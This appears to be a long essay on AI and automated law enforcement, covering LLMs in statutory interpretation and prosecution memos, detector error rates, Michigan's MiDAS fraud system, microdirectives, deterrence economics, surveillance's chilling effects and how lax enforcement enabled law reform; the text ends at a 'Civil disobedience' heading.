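Some judges have started to ask such questions of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Kevin Newsom, an American judge who used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Supporters say these models are a better guide than a judge's intuition to how most people use a word, and that they leave judges less room to pick a convenient dictionary. The paper objects that a single fluent answer hides the rival readings the parties are arguing about and makes a choice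 between them look like a fact about language.

Tests in 2025 found more basic problems. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) warns judges against relying on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of its confidence. The models it tested also gave unstable answers about ordinary meaning. It notes evidence that GPT-5's answers change less when a question is reworded, though they still did not match human judgments well. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72 per cent on factual correctness but less than 40 per cent on legal reasoning.

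*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) tested a task closer to enforcement. The researchers took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offenses and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 memos on whether to prosecute, each with a score on a 100-point scale where anything above 50 favored charges. They expected to find racial bias but found no significant difference between Black and white suspects. The model favored prosecution almost everywhere. Even when the request came from a defense lawyer and included detailed instructions, the average score was about 74.

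That figure is less damning than it looks, because the defense version asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. The results for cases with legal flaws are more worrying. The researchers made a second version of each report with an added problem, such as unconstitutional police conduct or evidence that the suspect had not committed the crime. With the same detailed defense request, a minor flaw lowered the score by about 4 points and a moderate one by about 6. Only a severe flaw lowered it substantially, by about 35 points. One memo predicted charges in a cocaine case while acknowledging that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

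GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, and current models reason far better, so these scores are now mostly of historical interest. The method is still useful because a general lean towards prosecution is obvious across thousands of memos, but a reader could easily miss it in one. If many prosecutors' offices used the same model, they would all lean the same way. Pulvino and colleagues worry that this would move criminal justice policy decisions from elected prosecutors to the companies that build the models.

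Better models will make fewer mistakes on questions with clear answers. In the ambulance case, though, a very capable model could set out both readings and the best argument for each, and lawyers might still disagree about which should win. Courts resolve such disagreements partly because they have the authority to do so. They hear both sides and give reasons, which a higher court can reject. When judges read a statute differently, their conflicting decisions also alert a higher court to the disagreement. If one model decides every case, the conflict may never appear, and a bad reading could be repeated in a million decisions without anyone noticing.

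### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose the rule is clear and the software correctly classifies 99 per cent of violators and 99 per cent of everyone else. In a country of 10 million people where 1 per cent break the rule, it flags 99,000 of the 100,000 violators. It also flags 1 per cent of the 9.9 million people who followed the rule, which is another 99,000, so half of the people it flags are innocent.

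The result depends heavily on the violation's base rate, which is how common it is. The table uses the same detector and the same 10 million people throughout.

| Share of people who break the rule | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950,000 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 990,000 | 90,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 91% |
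| 0.01% | 990 | 99,990 | 99% |

Automatic detection is therefore more trustworthy for offenses that nearly everyone commits, such as speeding, than for rare ones. But the rare offenses are often the serious ones, where a false accusation does the most harm.

Repeated checks make a false flag more likely. If the detector checks everyone once a month and its errors are independent, a person who never breaks the rule has about an 11 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once in a year. If it checks every day, the chance is about 97 per cent.

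A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the 198,000 flagged people take another such test, also 99 per cent accurate, it will flag 98,010 violators again but only 990 innocent people. But similar software using the same bad data could repeat the first mistake. A human reviewer may not help much either, because even trained professionals tend to defer to a computer's suggestion.

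Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes how a wrong flag can harm someone. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee, after AI linked her to a bank fraud case in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jails in the two states. A judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve, and she walked out into the North Dakota winter in the summer clothes she was arrested in.

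### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud in October 2013. Engstrom (2024) recounts in *The Automated State* that MiDAS wrongly flagged thousands of people, who had only days to respond. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the computer had made without human involvement and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

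In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked, according to the plaintiffs. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks and compared the result with the income she had reported. Suppose a woman earned $650 a week for the first ten weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the last three. She truthfully reported no income for those three weeks. MiDAS would divide her $6,500 by 13 and treat her as having hidden $500 in each of them.

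The system then sent her a questionnaire. It asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to the money, but it did not explain why the agency suspected her. Many people received it only through an online account they no longer checked. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find that she had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take it from her wages and tax refunds.

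This breached several duties that American law imposes on the state before it takes away someone's benefits or property. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that before the state ends someone's welfare payments, it must give them adequate notice of the reasons and a chance to answer the evidence in front of an impartial decision-maker, who must explain the decision. MiDAS issued accusations without reasons, and many people never saw the accusation at all. The system treated a failure to respond as proof of intent to deceive. Many people had no real chance to contest the finding until after the agency had made it.

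In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people whose money the agency had seized could sue the state for damages. The state agreed to pay $20 million. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar error. It averaged annual income over two-week periods and used the result to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on this method was invalid.

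Other American systems have failed in other ways. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the program worked. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the required public process. One ended health coverage for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no law authorized.

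Engstrom thinks MiDAS gets too much attention. He argues that every horror story has a matching success, where automation makes government more accurate and fairer, and that we learn little about the many other tools agencies use from repeating the worst cases. He is right that MiDAS was crude, and a better program would not have spread wages evenly over weeks when someone had no job. But even with much better software, the agency could have withheld its reasons and treated silence as guilt. Engstrom himself notes that individual appeals do little to fix a fault that affects everyone.

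Proper hearings may cost less than governments fear. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the state. If the detector in the country of 10 million flags 198,000 people and each gets an hour with an official, the hearings would take about 110 full-time staff. That is a modest expense if it clears 99,000 innocent people. Giving five million people an hour each for a minor offense would be much harder, but in that case the detector is wrong about only one flag in a hundred, and most people might accept a small fine without a hearing.

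### Rules for one person at a time

Some legal scholars expect computers to write the rules as well as enforce them. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call the result microdirectives, instructions that tell one person how to comply with the law in one situation. A legislature would set a goal, such as an acceptable risk of a crash, and software would work out what each driver had to do to meet it. Our driver might see a speed limit of 62 on her dashboard on a dry, empty road and 38 in the rain, while a new driver behind her sees 34.

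A fixed speed limit of 50 is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. A vague standard such as "drive safely" suits both conditions but leaves drivers guessing how fast they may go. A microdirective could adapt to conditions and still give drivers an exact limit. It could even raise the limit for a driver rushing an injured child to hospital, building in some of the equity that now depends on a sympathetic officer.

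Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives*, by Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, presents personal legal instructions from the government as a threat to freedom. The system would need constant surveillance to know each person's situation, and it would record every instruction people ignored as evidence against them. Schneier and Penney also fear that instructions about what people may say would make them afraid to speak or act freely. They cite automated notices to websites to remove material that may infringe copyright as an early example. Robohub notes that these systems often remove lawful material too. The law professor Harry Surden concluded from this that an appeal should be as easy as a removal.

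Whether microdirectives would still be general depends on which part of the system counts as the law. The legislature's goal and the formula could apply to everyone, but the instruction "drive at 38" applies to one driver for a few seconds. Fuller's requirement of generality is easier to satisfy if the formula is the law and the instruction merely applies it. But someone has to choose the formula. Robinson's *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law* describes law that an algorithm calibrates to produce some balance of outcomes, and people disagree about what that balance should be. A formula that gives more weight to journey times allows more crashes, so legislators should have to vote on it.

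Publicity is the harder requirement to meet. The driver would know her own limit at each moment, but not what it will be tomorrow or why her neighbor's is higher. That would make it hard for her to plan, and Raz values predictable law mainly because it lets people plan. She would also find it hard to complain of unequal treatment, because she has no common rule for comparing her limit with her neighbor's. Publishing the formula would help only if she could also see the data that went into it and recalculate the result. If the formula is a neural network with billions of parameters, she could do all of this and still be unable to explain the number to a judge.

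Many motorways already have something similar, electronic signs that lower the speed limit in fog or heavy traffic, and few people think these signs threaten the rule of law. The limit changes from minute to minute, but everyone on that stretch of road sees the same one, and a driver who gets a ticket can ask for the record of what the sign showed. A microdirective based only on the road and the weather could work in the same way. But if it were based on a driver's age, health or driving record, she could not check that it had treated her equally without learning private facts about other drivers.

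## Would people obey more if nearly every violation were caught?

Suppose the invented town solves its problems of interpretation. The software counts one violation per trip, makes almost no mistakes, and catches the driver nearly every time she goes above 50. She knows all this, so she would probably slow down. It is harder to predict whether she would also obey the rules that no camera covers, or still respect the council that made them.

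### How large should the fine be?

The standard economic theory of punishment treats crime as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. A state can deter them by catching more offenders or punishing each one more heavily. Catching people is expensive, so Becker asked how much a society should spend on it and "how many offenders should go unpunished".

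His colleague George Stigler thought cost was the one decisive reason to accept incomplete enforcement. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that a state with enough police officers could identify almost every speeding car, but he thought it would come close to spending that much only on crimes of enormous importance. If cameras and software can do the officers' work for almost nothing, cost no longer justifies incomplete detection. The best penalties under the theory would then change too.

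Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the usual formula, which they trace back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Let *h* be the harm that a violation does, *p* the chance that the violator has to pay, and *f* the fine. On average a violation costs her *p* × *f*, so if she is indifferent to risk, she will commit it whenever she gains more than that. Economists want her to do so only when she gains more than the harm she causes. Both conditions hold when *p* × *f* = *h*, so the fine should be

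*f* = *h* / *p*.

The table applies this to a violation that does $100 of harm.

| Chance of having to pay | Fine that matches the harm | Average penalty if the fine stays at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 50% | $200 | $2,500 |
| 95% | $105 | $4,750 |
| 100% | $100 | $5,000 |

If the chance of being caught rises from 2 to 95 per cent and the fine stays the same, violators pay on average more than 47 times what they should.

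When detection is expensive, the theory favors rare, heavy fines. A city could halve the chance of catching speeders and double the fine, which would leave the average penalty unchanged and save money on patrols. Polinsky and Shavell show that if people are indifferent to risk, this reasoning leads to fines as large as the offender's wealth. But most people would rather pay $100 for certain than face a 2 per cent chance of losing $5,000. Polinsky and Shavell note that if raising the chance of detection cost nothing, the best policy for such people would be to catch everyone and set the fine equal to the harm.

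Legislatures have not followed the formula, so a council cannot find the right fine by scaling down the old one. The driver in the invented town gets one $200 ticket for about 27,500 violations. If each brief drift up to 54 does 5 cents of harm by slightly raising the risk of a crash, the formula gives a fine of $1,375 under the old patrols and about 5 cents under cameras that catch 95 per cent of violations. The $200 fine would have been too low before the cameras and about 3,800 times too high after them. The council would have to estimate the harm from each violation, which it may never have done.

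The formula also counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. That makes sense for a driver who is late for a job interview, but Stigler objected that society places no value on what someone gains from murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell accept that excluding such gains would justify more deterrence, possibly enough to stop the conduct altogether. Better detection might still justify shorter sentences for assault, but not sentences so short that an attacker might think the assault was worth the punishment.

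Stigler argued that heavy penalties must still leave people a reason not to do something worse. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take five thousand. A driver fined $200 for reaching 51 likewise has little financial reason to stay under 70 if the fine is the same. Automated fines would therefore have to rise with speed.

Stigler added that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obeying the law then protects people less from punishment. This effect is small if a camera is reasonably accurate. If 99 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of everyone else are fined, obeying the law still reduces a driver's expected fine by about 99 per cent. Such mistakes probably do more harm by reducing confidence in the system, an effect Stigler also mentioned.

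### Does a higher chance of getting caught change behavior?

Criminologists have long thought that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In his review *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the claim to the certainty of being caught. Very long sentences seem to add little deterrence. In California, people with two "strikes", who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. In Florida, young people did not commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and became subject to the adult courts.

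More policing has clearer effects. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force, and robberies rose sharply. Fraud, which depends less on whether police are on the street, changed less.

Most of this evidence concerns officers whom people can see. Nagin thinks the police deter crime mainly by being where someone might otherwise commit it, and he finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. A camera that produces a ticket three weeks later catches people afterwards, so it will deter only those who know about it and remember it. Drivers do seem to notice speed cameras. Cecilia Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2010 and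 found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 per cent near camera sites. Many of the studies were weak, but almost all found a benefit.

Nagin also warns that detection deters only if something unpleasant follows. In the invented country, an offender's risk of being charged stays at 1 per cent even under full detection. Once people realize this, most will have little more reason to obey than before. The minister's critics are the exception, because they know that officials are likely to open their files. If officials can choose whom to charge, full detection could therefore deter dissidents without doing much to deter burglars.

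The clearest measurement of the effect of detection alone also comes from Denmark. Until May 2005, Danish police could add a suspect's DNA to the national database only for a few very serious offenses, and only if the investigation needed it. A reform then let them add the DNA of anyone charged with an offense carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, including burglary and simple assault. By October, the share of charged offenders whose DNA went on file had risen from 4 to almost 40 per cent.

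Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, used this jump as a natural experiment. They compared men aged 18 to 30 who were charged in the two years before the reform with those charged in the two years after it, leaving out the summer when the police were still adjusting. The sample covered almost 67,000 charges. Since the men had little control over when they were charged, the main difference between those charged just before and just after the reform should be how many had their DNA on file.

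Registration reduced a man's chance of a conviction for a new crime within a year by 6.5 percentage points, or 42 per cent. The effect lasted at least three years and was larger for first-time offenders. Younger registered men were also more likely to enroll in education, and older ones were more likely to have a job. Anker and colleagues think that keeping people from committing crimes may improve the course of their lives.

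A database also helps the police catch people, which makes registered men look more criminal than they are. To separate this effect from deterrence, the researchers looked at charges brought within three weeks of a crime. The laboratory usually took up to four weeks to process a sample, so a database match could hardly have led to these charges, and any fall in them had to come from deterrence. The researchers estimated that raising the chance of detection by 1 per cent, say from 20 to 20.2 per cent, reduced crime by about 2.7 per cent.

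That figure cannot be extrapolated to near-total detection, because registration made the police only 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to identify the offender. If the figure held all the way from a 2 per cent chance of being caught to a 95 per cent chance, 100,000 crimes would shrink to about three, which is implausible. People also commit some crimes in anger or while drunk, when they may not think about the risk at all.

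The Danish database is a filtered dragnet. It identifies a man only when his DNA matches a trace from a crime, and it does not record where he goes or whom he meets. The study is therefore good evidence that making offenders easier to identify can deter burglary and assault, but it does not show that the state must watch everyone to deter these crimes.

### Why people obey when nobody is watching

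A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, with no camera there, must have some reason other than fear of a fine. In the 1980s the American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and found that those who considered the police and courts legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, even after he allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. They judged legitimacy largely by whether officials had treated them fairly, for example by listening to them and being neutral.

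Tyler (2024) accepts that deterrence works too, and concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that the likelihood of punishment affects behavior most, followed by its speed and then its severity. AI could make punishment both likelier and faster. A dashboard could tell the driver about a fine within seconds, while she still remembers what she did.

The evidence on legitimacy is weaker than its influence suggests. Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed it in 2017 and found a strong association between fair treatment and obedience, but little proof that one causes the other. People who already respect the law may both obey it and judge the police to be fair. Attempts to change people's views have also had mixed results. When officers in Queensland, Australia, followed a courteous script at roadside breath tests, drivers thought better of the police. Researchers then tried something similar in Scotland, and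 drivers' opinions got slightly worse.

If Tyler is right, a speed camera should do well on neutrality and badly on listening. Whether drivers accept the system would then depend largely on how disputed tickets are handled. A driver who can explain to a person that her son was in the ambulance ahead may accept it even if she loses. Michigan used software to accuse claimants of fraud without giving them reasons, so they had little cause to accept the system.

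**Control and distrust.** Control may also make people less willing to behave well. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-person game. A worker received 120 points and could give any number of them to a boss, who got twice that number. Before the worker decided, the boss could require a minimum contribution. In the version with a 10-point minimum, workers gave about 23 points on average if the boss left the choice to them, and about 17.5 if the boss set the minimum. Most workers gave less when controlled, and most of those who disliked the control called it a sign of distrust.

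Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low- and medium-control versions four times with 476 students. They again found that control made some people less generous, but usually not by enough to cancel out its benefits. When another 228 people played for a flat payment that didn't depend on their choices, the drop in generosity outweighed the benefits. People apparently object to control more strongly when the stakes are imaginary, so surveys in which people say that cameras would make them less cooperative may exaggerate this effect.

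The game also differs from law enforcement in that the boss chooses to distrust one worker, whereas a speed camera measures everybody. In a later version of the experiment, Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that control did less damage when it was not aimed at a single person. This suggests that software that picks out individual drivers as suspicious would cause more resentment than a camera that records every car.

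The law also requires less than the boss wanted. The worker could give far more than the minimum, but a driver who grudgingly slows to 50 has fully complied with the speed limit. Any loss of goodwill would affect behavior that the law cannot easily require, such as coming forward as a witness or letting another car merge.

People may react worse to monitoring by software than by a person. In experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University asked people to come up with ideas while either an AI or a human appeared to monitor them. Those who thought an AI was watching complained more, felt they had less autonomy, and produced fewer ideas. The difference faded when people heard that the AI was there to help them improve. The tasks were short and didn't involve breaking the law, so the results only hint at how people would react to AI policing.

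### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence against fines is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price*, a 20-week study of ten Israeli day-care centers. After the first four weeks, six of the centers began fining parents ten shekels, then about three dollars, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six centers roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine near the end of the study.

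Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. The fine may also have removed their guilt, since they were now paying the teacher for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) acknowledge in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that the original study had only weekly averages for each center, which cannot show whether many parents were late occasionally or a few were late all the time.

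Later evidence is less dramatic. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people about similar situations involving day care and taxes. Respondents said they would break the rule less if there was a fine and return to their old behavior once it ended. Fines hardly weakened their social reasons for complying. Metcalf and colleagues note that this was a survey rather than a field experiment, and people may predict their own behavior badly. Still, a study of ten day-care centers is not enough to conclude that fines generally backfire.

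Speeding drivers also differ from the parents in that they don't know the people they endanger, and most countries already fine them, so a camera doesn't turn a favor into a transaction. But the economic formula creates a similar problem. Under it, the fine should equal the harm when detection is nearly certain, and a small, predictable charge looks much like a toll. The driver could reasonably conclude that the council sells the right to drive at 54 for 5 cents.

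An economist might accept that, since the driver will speed only when it is worth more to her than the harm it does, but a council that meant to forbid speeding would not. In 1984 the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction for doing something forbidden. To keep the fine from becoming a price, the council could raise it steeply with each repeat offence or add penalty points that eventually lead to the driver losing her licence. Either would take the penalty above the harm, so the council has to decide whether it wants to forbid brief drifts up to 54 or just charge for them.

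### What surveillance does to lawful behavior

Monitoring can also discourage people from doing legal things, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Jon Penney, who later co-wrote the warning about microdirectives, reported in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by at least a fifth after the revelations, though reading the articles was legal.

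Other news may have contributed to that fall, and fewer visits to an encyclopedia is a small harm by itself. But the same mechanism applies to AI monitoring. People avoid more lawful behavior when they can't tell exactly what a rule forbids, or when they fear that software will misread them. A precise speed limit discourages little lawful behavior, except perhaps driving just under it. Monitoring for extremism or "suspicious" travel could discourage much more, because the software flags conduct that breaks no rule.

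Some effects of surveillance last long after it ends. By the end of the 1980s, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had well over 150,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16 million people. Its district offices had recruited informers at different rates, so neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border could have quite different numbers of them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares such counties after Germany reunified in 1990. Where there had been more informers, people trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less, and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed.

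Comparing neighboring areas is much better than comparing whole regions, but a district office that recruited more informers may also have been harsher in other ways. The study also cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of what the Stasi did with the information, such as blocking people's careers. A government that collected similar records but rarely used them might do less harm.

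The Stasi evidence is also a stronger warning about state searches of private devices than about speed cameras. The Stasi's informers were colleagues, friends and sometimes spouses, so East Germans had good reason to distrust the people around them. Someone who knows that a street camera records her may resent the government without becoming suspicious of her neighbor. But if the police can access a conversation recorded by a friend's doorbell, car or phone, the friend becomes an informer without choosing to.

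### Popitz and the value of not knowing

In 1968 the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that no system of norms could survive complete knowledge of how people behave. He borrowed the idea from the novelist William Thackeray, who had imagined a world in which every wrongdoer is found out and punished, the headmaster as well as the schoolboys.

Popitz thought that people respect many rules partly because they underestimate how often others break them. If everyone learned the true figure, such a rule would start to look like one that nobody takes seriously. He also thought that punishment works only while most people escape it, because a penalty that falls on nearly everybody no longer singles anyone out.

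Both claims have some support. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues reported in 2017 that more British taxpayers paid what they owed after receiving a letter saying that nine out of ten people paid on time. No council could truthfully say the same about speeding. Nagin suggests that the certainty of punishment deters partly because of informal consequences, such as the disapproval of family and friends, which may far outweigh the legal penalty. If the invented country convicted the half of its adults who commit a crime each year, few employers could turn away everyone with a criminal record, and the threat of one would deter people much less.

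Popitz's argument applies only to common violations. Publishing the true number of murders does not weaken the rule against murder, because the figure shows that almost everyone obeys it. People may also overestimate how common some violations are, such as benefit fraud, and publishing the true figure would then strengthen the rule. Detection also changes how people behave. If cameras cut speeding by 90 per cent in their first month, the published figures would soon show that most drivers obey the limit.

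But people also lose faith in rules that others break freely. Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, opposes perfect enforcement but accepts that the gap between a rule and people's behavior must not grow too wide, because people may then take the rule less seriously and see it as less legitimate. A driver who keeps to 50 while everyone overtakes her may well feel foolish, and using cameras to fine the others would give her a reason to keep obeying the limit.

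Both arguments can be right, because they fit different violations. Drivers can already see how many people speed, so detection would reveal little, and enforcement could restore some respect for the limit. Tax evasion is mostly hidden, and an honest taxpayer who learned that half the neighbors were cheating might start to cheat too. Popitz's worry is strongest for hidden, common violations that the state records but rarely punishes, because people would learn that many others break the rule and usually go unpunished.

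If a government detects nearly every violation but officials choose which ones to punish, outsiders can check whether those choices are fair only if they can see how many violations went unpunished. Publishing those numbers would show everyone how rarely the rule is enforced. The government could avoid that embarrassment by keeping them secret, but then nobody could find out whether it was charging 50 of the minister's critics instead of five.

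### Can people be responsible if they cannot disobey?

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) raises an objection that would remain even if perfect compliance were achievable and popular. His starting point is that when people hold one another responsible, they assume the other person can understand what a rule requires and bring herself to follow it. She may have no right to break the rule, but she is able to, unlike a machine running a program.

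Günther compares several ways of making people comply, including speed bumps and modules that slow a car automatically. A driver can still speed over a concrete bump if she accepts the damage to her car, but the module removes that choice. If AI ensured compliance everywhere in this way, nobody would need to judge what a rule requires or find the will to follow it, and holding people responsible could become unnecessary. Günther fears that people would then lose the abilities that responsibility depends on, including the ability to criticize the rules themselves.

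He does not reject every such device. He thinks it would be hard to object publicly to a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit or stops a drunk person from starting it. He sees the question as one of degree, with the danger beginning when technology replaces responsibility instead of assisting it. He does not say how much automation would be too much, and his fear that people's moral abilities would wither rests more on other philosophers' arguments than on experiments. The Danish study points slightly the other way, since the men who faced a greater risk of detection were more likely to find work or return to education, though staying out of trouble is a different skill from judging whether a rule is just.

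Günther's objection also applies much more strongly to technical prevention than to perfect enforcement. He himself says that people remain free to deviate when they face significant penalties. A driver who knows a fine is certain can still speed to the hospital and pay it, but one whose car can't exceed 50 doesn't have that choice.

Perfect enforcement could still make it harder to tell why people obey. Today, someone who drives slowly past a school when no officer is around gives her passengers some evidence that she cares about the children. Under perfect enforcement, a reckless driver would slow down too, just to avoid a fine. A parent looking for someone to drive her child to school would learn less from a clean driving record, because nearly everyone would have one.

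## Would full detection help or hinder the reform of bad laws?

Suppose the invented town has a wide, straight road with no houses on it, and its limit of 50 is too low. Under the old patrols, most people drive along it at 57. After a few years the council's engineers notice that hardly anyone has crashed there, and they recommend a limit of 60. If cameras had fined every driver above 50, few people would have driven at 57, and the engineers would have had little evidence that this speed was safe. But the council would also have received a thousand angry letters in the first week, and might have raised the limit to stop them.

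People have turned each half of this story into a general argument about bad laws. One is that people discover a law is mistaken by breaking it and getting away with it, so full detection would keep mistaken laws in place. The other is that people tolerate bad laws because they can break them, so strict enforcement would get those laws repealed.

### Learning by breaking the law

The first argument owes much of its popularity to Moxie Marlinspike's *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013). Marlinspike, a security engineer who later created the messaging app Signal, wrote it days after the first Snowden revelations. Minnesota had just legalized same-sex marriage, and Colorado and Washington had legalized marijuana. He asked how people could have decided that marijuana should be legal "if nobody had ever used it", or accepted same-sex marriage if nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship.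 He thought that free speech alone could not bring about such changes, because people's experiences shape what they want.

Custers compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations do a species no good, but a species without any cannot adapt. Likewise, most violations are useless or harmful, but a few show that a rule no longer makes sense. Mutations help a species only because natural selection then acts on them. In Custers's comparison, legislators and courts do the selecting, and they can respond only to violations they hear about. A man who smokes marijuana alone for forty years and tells nobody may have learned something, but he has not changed the law. Marlinspike's argument therefore depends on violations that the police miss or ignore but many other people know about.

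The American law professors Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal described cases like this in *Property Outlaws* (2007). Some people break property law to make a point, and others, like the settlers who occupied federal land without permission in the early nineteenth century, just want the property. There were too many settlers to evict, and in 1841 Congress gave squatters the right to buy the land they had settled, ahead of other bidders. Their lawbreaking had shown how badly people wanted small farms, but not what was wanted by the Native American nations that had recently owned much of that land. A legislature can learn from mass disobedience what the lawbreakers want, but it also needs to know what other people want.

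Fallon, in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, wants American courts to protect some room for lawbreaking under the Fourth Amendment, because law evolves in response to lawbreaking. A filtered dragnet would not leave that room, because it identifies every offender, including anyone later generations would consider right.

### Did lax enforcement cause the reforms?

American police made about 870,000 marijuana arrests in 2007, five years before Colorado and Washington voted to legalize the drug. But most users never got caught, and Thomas thinks it plausible that their experience helped change opinion. He cites a survey article reporting that support for legalization rose from 12 per cent in 1969 to more than half.

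Enforcement helped as well. In the 1990s, people with AIDS and cancer bought marijuana more or less openly from a San Francisco club that the city tolerated. State agents raided the club in August 1996, and the publicity helped the campaign for medical marijuana, which Californians approved that November. The patients could not have shown that the drug eased their nausea if the police had stopped them from getting it, and fewer voters would have heard of them without the raid.

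Marlinspike also underestimates how much people would know in his thought experiment. He imagines perfect enforcement since the 1850s, but states banned marijuana only in the early twentieth century, so some people could have tried it legally. Schneier (2013) recommended the essay in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, and one reader replied that people could try things in another state or country. That works if some other place allows them, but the Dutch coffee shops where many tourists first bought marijuana exist because prosecutors there have declined since the 1970s to enforce a ban that is still law.

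Sodomy laws fit the argument less well at first and better later. In 1961, Illinois became the first state to repeal its law, as part of a general revision of its criminal code. Few voters had asked for the repeal. The legislators followed a model code written by lawyers, who knew of Alfred Kinsey's 1948 estimate that 37 per cent of American men had had some sexual experience with another man. Kinsey's sample was unrepresentative, but his figure made it hard to believe that the law concerned only a few people. He got it by promising his interviewees secrecy. A state with near-total detection could produce much better figures for every law, and legislators could use them without knowing anyone's name, as long as the state did not punish the people it counted.

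By the time of the marriage campaigns, millions of Americans knew gay couples personally. Thomas suggests that weaker enforcement helped by making it easier for couples to live together, which activists had long seen as a way to win acceptance. These couples needed only for the police to leave them alone, so in principle they could have lived just as openly under full detection if officials never acted on the records.

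A law can do harm even if nobody is prosecuted under it. Christopher Leslie, an American law professor, gathered evidence of this in a 2000 article on the injuries inflicted by "unenforced" sodomy laws. Employers and family courts could treat gay people as criminals even if they had never been charged. In 1991 Georgia's attorney general withdrew a job offer to a lawyer, Robin Shahar, after learning that she planned to marry a woman. He argued that employing her would make it harder for his office to uphold the state's sodomy law. In 1995 Virginia's highest court took a boy from his mother, Sharon Bottoms, and gave him to his grandmother, noting among other things that the mother's sexual conduct with her partner was a felony. No prosecutor had charged either woman with sodomy. Both were open about their relationships, but a searchable record of violations would also have exposed people who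 kept theirs secret.

Leslie's evidence counts against relying on non-enforcement to make bad laws harmless, and even more heavily against full detection that lets officials choose when to enforce. Striking a law down does not always end the harm. The Supreme Court held sodomy laws unconstitutional in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), but Peterson reports in *The Walking Dead* that American police were still arresting people under equivalent statutes eighteen years later. States also required people with convictions for consensual sodomy to register as sex offenders.

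Lax enforcement probably helped both reforms, though it was one cause among several and harmed some groups more than others. Thomas points out that attitudes to drugs changed most among white graduates, who could use them with little risk, while courts kept convicting young Black men out of proportion to their drug use. The people who learned that the law was too harsh were often not the ones it punished. If the police had searched student dormitories as often as they searched poor neighborhoods, the ban might have ended sooner.

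### Civil disobedience

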